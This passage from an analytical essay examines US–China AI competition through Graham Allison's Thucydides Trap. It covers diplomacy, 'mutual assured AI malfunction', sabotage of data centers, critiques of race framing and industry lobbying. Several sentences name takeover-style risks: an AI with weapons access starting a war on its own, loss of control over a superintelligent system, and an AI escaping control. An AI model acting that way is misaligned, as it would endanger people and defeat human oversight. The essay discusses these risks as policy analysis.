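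Allison urged talks with China, though many American strategists thought it foolish to discuss AI with a rival while they were still confused about it themselves. He replied that the nuclear strategists had been just as confused. One of his examples that fits AI well is the electronic locks American engineers developed to prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorization. The United States then had an interest in the Soviet Union fitting similar locks, because a Soviet weapon outside Moscow's control would have endangered Americans too.

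The memo also gives a reason to doubt how much talks could achieve. Allison called proposals to nationalize the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy". Short of a catastrophe, he expected the American government to have no more success limiting AI over the next decade than it had limiting social media. If he is right, the government cannot credibly promise China that American companies will slow down, though it can still make promises about its own armed forces.

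At Davos in January 2026, Allison described "mutual deterrence" in trade between the United States and China, as reported in *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (Xu, 2026). After American tariffs reached 145 percent and China tightened its control of rare earths, each government saw how badly the other could hurt it, and they reached a truce. Allison thought this made the relationship more stable, though he did not call it desirable. He also wanted the two governments to talk continuously and privately about possible misunderstandings.

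Trade deterrence works because both sides can see the damage and reverse much of it once they make a deal. A country that fell far behind in AI might not get that chance, so trade deterrence does not provide the plateau that Allison and Schmidt had failed to find in AI.

### Schmidt's search for a stalemate

Schmidt has put more weight than Allison on being first. At a Harvard forum in November 2024, which Allison moderated, he said that the United States was falling behind China, though he had said at an earlier forum that it was ahead. He was thinking of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The Harvard Crimson quoted him as saying that "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified", because such systems could do the work of scientists. He still wanted the two countries to agree not to let AI control weapons, because a system with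 direct access to weapons might start a war on its own.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Eric Schmidt published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, offers an answer to the question about a stalemate. It describes a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country seemed close to a technological lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, the others would have good reason to sabotage its project, first by spying and cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing its data centers. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect to get away with a bid for dominance. The three men thought that this condition already existed and that governments should try to make it stable.

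The main objection is that sabotage does not deter the way nuclear retaliation does. MAD threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack. Under the AI version, a government must act before any attack, based on a guess about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. The rival wins if the government waits too long, but acting too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product. The sabotage might also fail because a developer with copies of its model and spare data centers could start again. And a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, which makes other countries' guesses less accurate.

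Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone has a name for it. That is probably true, but the existence of this danger doesn't show that it will produce anything as stable as MAD.

Schmidt's idea of what it takes to win has changed as well. In October 2026 he published an essay in Foreign Affairs with the historian Niall Ferguson and the researcher Lisa Klaassen. As Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) explains, they compare the United States and China to empires because other countries depend on the models, chips and capital that the two control. They think the race may be decided by who can pay for it rather than by who reaches artificial general intelligence first. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's remark about a few months, since a spending contest takes years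 to decide.

According to the summary in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the essay treats arms control as a way to ease the rivalry. Governments would restrict models that crossed set thresholds in areas such as cyberattack and biological design, though monitoring would be difficult. A few months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement and described the races between companies and between superpowers as barely controlled.

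### What the two governments have agreed

Some of what Kissinger and Allison asked for in 2023 happened within weeks, but the domestic safeguards did not last.

| Proposal in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi discuss AI in person | They met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to government talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Mandatory safeguards for American companies | Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests in October 2023; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
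| A group of American and Chinese scientists advises the leaders | Scientists from both countries met unofficially |
| An international agency like the atomic one | No such agency exists |

Biden and Xi produced the clearest result of the Biden years in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrower version of what Schmidt suggested at Harvard that month. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision and neither can check whether the other keeps its word.

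In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a new US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

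The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That may matter more than the AI channel, because a hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

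### Whether a country can both win the race and limit it

Allison and Schmidt's comparison with Apple and Samsung supports the case for limits on AI less than they hoped. Samsung sells parts to Apple because both companies profit from the sale. Limits on AI would require each country to hold back from something that might help it win, which Apple has never had to do for Samsung's sake. Apple can also go to court if Samsung breaks a supply contract, but the United States and China would have no comparable court to enforce their agreement.

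The Cold War is a better guide. Allison argued in 2024 that each superpower most wanted to be the only nuclear power, but preferred two nuclear powers to many. They could therefore compete with each other and still cooperate to keep the bomb from everyone else. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, sees a similar common interest in AI. A model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it was built in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and he thinks the two governments can cooperate on such risks without trusting each other.

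The United States can accept limits of this sort and still try to win, because keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, guarding its models against theft and warning China about accidents would not reduce its lead. Limits on how fast or how far either country develops AI are harder to reconcile with that aim. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place. If that is right, an American government that wants such a deal has to accept that the United States might not stay ahead. Allison has not said that it should accept this.

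A government might accept limits on AI if it feared the race more than it feared losing its lead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on what each government wants most. If a government most wants to race ahead while the other holds back, it will be tempted to cheat on any agreement. If it believes that an unlimited race could end in disaster even for the winner, it does best to hold back as long as the other does, and the remaining problem is verifying that the other is holding back.

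In 2020, Allison and Schmidt gave reasons for the first view in their call to win and for the second in their five questions. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi says that the technology must develop under human control. As long as Trump dismisses this danger, he has little reason to accept a limit that would end the United States' lead.

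## Objections to describing AI development as a race

Most critics of race framing, which describes AI development in two countries as a contest that one of them will win, are responding to American officials and AI companies rather than to Allison. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is an exception. In *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?* (2025, in Chinese), Cai cites Allison directly and asks whether AI deepens the trap or offers a way out of it. The other critics' objections also apply to Allison, because he and Schmidt told Americans that they could and must win.

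### Whether the race has a finish line

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares AI to the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts landed on the Moon. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, thinks AI has no such end. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) describes separate contests over the best models, over chips and data centers, over global standards, and over the use of AI in factories, robots and weapons. A country can lead in one and trail in another. Kahl expects American firms to keep selling the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models and build AI into machines.

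Kahl still uses the word "race". Six months earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre counted at least five races between the two countries. He also wants the United States to compete with China while managing shared risks, which is close to Allison's position. Kahl and Allison differ mainly over measurement. Allison and Schmidt gathered figures under six headings and then gave China a single overall rating, "full-spectrum peer competitor", whereas Kahl would give several separate ratings.

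Rivals also copy each other quickly. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies can also train their models on a rival's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A leader that speeds up its own development may therefore speed up its rival's too.

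Copying the leader keeps a follower close but doesn't put it ahead. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who agrees that there is no finish line, thinks being behind matters more for some uses than for others. In an interview, Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour, an improvement few drivers need. In cybersecurity and military espionage, however, he thinks the second-best model "just may not work". Allison worries about these uses, among others, so being second could be dangerous even if the race has no end.

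### Whether a small lead could become decisive

A stronger reply from defenders of race framing is that AI might turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines this as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, says an AI system might provide this advantage by disabling a rival's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself so fast that nobody could catch up.

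AI self-improvement can turn a constant lead in time into an enormous lead in capability. Suppose one country is six months ahead and both improve at the same rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, because capability has no agreed unit.

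Arbel and Tokson doubt that such growth would last, because returns to research usually diminish and self-improving AI would still need chips and electricity. Graylin reports that China builds more new generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. (China added about a third of the American grid's capacity in 2024. Arbel and Tokson mistakenly write that it added more than the entire grid's.) Arbel and Tokson conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. That follows only if the leader slows down, because the follower stays 64 times behind while both countries keep doubling every month.

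The leading country would also have to use its advantage before growth slowed. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Graylin thinks an AI lead would fade within weeks or months unless the country holding it launched an all-out attack. The only alternative Arbel and Tokson add is threatening to annihilate the rival. American leaders have not publicly said that they mean either of these by "winning".

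Nuclear weapons make the attack harder still. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. This seems persuasive, since an attacker who missed a few warheads could lose several cities. But nuclear weapons protect a country only from invasion and destruction, and a rival with a large lead in AI might still dominate it in trade, spying and conventional weapons.

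Roggeveen suggests that the value of coming first depends on the conflict. The first country to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War could use it to win. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War.

### What China is trying to build

Graylin writes that "a race is not a race" if the competitors have different goals. In his view, the United States is rushing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), while China is applying existing AI across its economy.

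Chinese policy documents give him some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer finds no concerted government attempt to pool computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

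Beijing's handling of American chips also seems inconsistent with a sprint toward AGI. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, Beijing made Chinese companies seek permission to buy them. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. But the restriction could be part of a longer race, because it forces Chinese laboratories to help build up a domestic chip industry.

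The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that general intelligence requires a body that can act in the physical world.

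The American government does not have a single goal for AI either. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is much like the goal Graylin attributes to China. Goals may differ more between companies that want AGI and governments that mostly want growth and influence than between the two governments.

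Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones, and a government can change its mind. Graylin grants that Beijing can direct its companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. If Chinese laboratories stay a few months behind, China could decide quite late to race and still be a serious competitor.

### How racing could defeat itself

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a crash program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, its top recommendation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) turns the assumption behind such a program against it. The argument runs as follows:

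1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. China would therefore see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival.
3. The United States could not hide the project, because rivals would notice its electricity use and the movements of leading researchers.
4. China would have to accept permanent subordination or attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers and chip factories.
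5. To finish before anyone else, the United States would have to hurry, probably by letting AI do much of the research. It would then have less time to learn how to control a system more powerful than any army.
6. Even if it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower Congress and the courts.

People who want to race usually accept that AI would give a decisive advantage, so they cannot easily dismiss the argument that a rival might start a war to prevent it. If they deny that AI would be decisive, they lose their main reason for a crash program. A middle position is that AI might be valuable enough to justify fierce competition but not decisive enough to make a rival start a war.

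The second and fourth steps closely resemble the Thucydides Trap, except that the frightened country is the rising power, as Japan was in 1941. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that feared AI would disarm it might therefore attack, even if Fearon is right that AI could not.

History gives some reason to doubt that China would attack American data centers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference. Those officials did not expect a few Chinese bombs to disarm the United States, though, so they had less to fear than China would in this scenario. China would also risk retaliation from a nuclear power.

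The usual reply to the argument against racing is that a country that slows down alone gives its rival the lead. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans who paused for safety could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The argument against racing does not refute his warning, because it shows only that both countries would be better off if neither raced. AI Frontiers accepts this and proposes that both countries hold back and monitor each other's computing power. It argues that imperfect monitoring would be enough if both sides feared a race more than they wanted to win one, but Vance's side disputes that this condition holds.

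Experts also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. In the same RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when no government knows what its rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but a government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage would have a strong incentive to hide its progress.

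### Who uses the race argument, and to what effect

Researchers were warning against describing AI development as a race before Allison took up the subject. In 2018 Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reviewed a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and argued that exaggerating China's strengths would encourage zero-sum thinking. They cited Eric Schmidt's 2017 prediction that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. They also questioned Lee's description of China as the Saudi Arabia of data, because most data sets are useful only for questions about what they record. Allison and Schmidt later used the same comparison.

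*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including conflict and carelessness about safety. Arbel and Tokson describe how the rhetoric might produce the race. One country invests to protect itself, the other takes this as a threat and invests more, and each then sees the other's investment as proof that it was right to worry.

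There is little direct evidence that race talk has had this effect. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference said the American plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China, but this is one person's account. American alarm began largely as a response to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so talk alone did not create the rivalry. The two governments also agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 despite a year of official race talk.

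#### Evidence that companies used it

According to Transformer, whose article draws on work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave Americans behind China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Hendrycks, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including looser copyright rules.

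Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded research centers that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. A company can also profit from a true argument, so Wang's interest in defense contracts is a reason to check his figures on Chinese spending but doesn't make them wrong.

#### Evidence that it changed policy

It is hard to show that warnings about losing a race with China have blocked AI regulation. In 2025 lobbyists and advertisements invoked China in support of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In California, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a safety-testing bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the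 largest models.

People also use the argument to support opposite policies. At an event in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, replied that it was good for American technology to spread, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Because the argument can support both restricting and selling chips, it cannot alone explain which one a government chooses.

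Biden's chip restrictions of October 2022 are probably the best example of race framing affecting policy. Schmidt's commission had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, which went further than his paper with Allison. Transformer traces the restrictions to a small group of officials, some from research centers that took the race seriously. Nvidia opposed such controls, so the chip industry's wishes don't fully explain the restrictions, and the officials seem to have believed the race argument.

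Trump's planned executive order of May 2026 is a closer test of lobbying's influence. It would have set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. About three hours before the signing, Trump called it off and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had called him that morning to object. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, although Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order.

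The timing suggests that the calls mattered, but something other than the China argument may have persuaded Trump. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a source who said Trump "just hates regulation". In *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. The White House released a version of the order on June 2, less than two weeks later, so the calls delayed the order without stopping it.

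The dispute also shows how much of their lead Americans might have to give up for safety. Ninety days is half of Jake Sullivan's estimate of that lead and at least as long as Graylin's. They would give up less if companies kept developing their next models while the government tested the latest ones.

### Whether the trap fits AI

Even if the two countries are racing, a theory drawn from wars between kingdoms and empires may explain little about AI. The Lowy Institute commentary on Xi's use of the phrase argues that the trap suits military confrontation between territorial powers. The United States and China also compete over chips, rare earths and technical standards, and they trade more than $500 billion of goods a year. The commentary warns that leaders who accept the comparison may treat every dispute as part of one great struggle and miss small, enforceable bargains.

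Allison's scheme also includes rivalries over a particular domain, such as sea power. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914, but trade did not prevent war between them. The American oil embargo on Japan shows that restricting an essential supply can lead to war, an uncomfortable precedent for restrictions on chips.

Cai takes a more balanced view. Cai thinks AI strengthens the trap because it can shift power within years instead of decades. Governments may also misjudge a rival's AI, which is harder to count than warheads. Civilian AI is easy to adapt for military use, and both countries fear they are running out of time to get ahead or catch up.

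Cai argues that the US–China rivalry is restrained by forces that Athens and Sparta did not have. No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American firms design them, Dutch machines print their circuits and factories in Taiwan manufacture most of them, while China refines rare earths and provides a huge market. Both governments would suffer from an AI system that escaped control. Researchers in the two countries share code and papers, and private companies hold much of the power that Allison's theory assigns to states. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", in which competition continues but the shared system limits how far it can go.

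Some of these restraints are getting weaker. American export controls have pushed China to make its own chips, and Graylin expects the two industries to depend on each other less. Cai advises China to become more self-sufficient in chips and models, which would reduce the dependence that is supposed to keep the peace. Shared code may last longer, because neither government can easily stop people from copying it.

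Allison has accepted part of this objection. He and Kissinger stressed that private companies are building AI, and he thinks mutual deterrence in trade has made the US–China relationship more stable. He has not said how a theory about states should treat companies that neither government fully controls. If a laboratory's commercial decision can alarm a rival government, such decisions may be a new cause of the conflict Allison warns about, and one that political leaders would have less power to prevent.

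### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on a few questions of fact. The first two matter most for judging whether anyone could win the race, and the others for judging whether it is wise to try.

| Question | Answer that supports race framing | Answer that supports its critics |
|---|---|---|
| How much will AI speed up AI research? | Enough to turn a lead of months into a vast gap in capability | Diminishing returns, chips and electricity will hold it back |
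| Could AI overcome a nuclear deterrent? | Yes, or it could dominate a rival without needing to | No, and the lead would fade before anyone could use it |
| How long can a laboratory keep a discovery to itself? | Long enough to use it, with good security | A few months at most |
| Would Beijing put its resources behind AGI? | It would if AGI seemed close | It would still put economic uses first |
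| Would a country close to superintelligence provoke an attack? | Its rivals would be deterred | Fear could make them strike first |
| How much of a lead would safety testing cost? | Enough to let China catch up | Little, because development continues during the tests |
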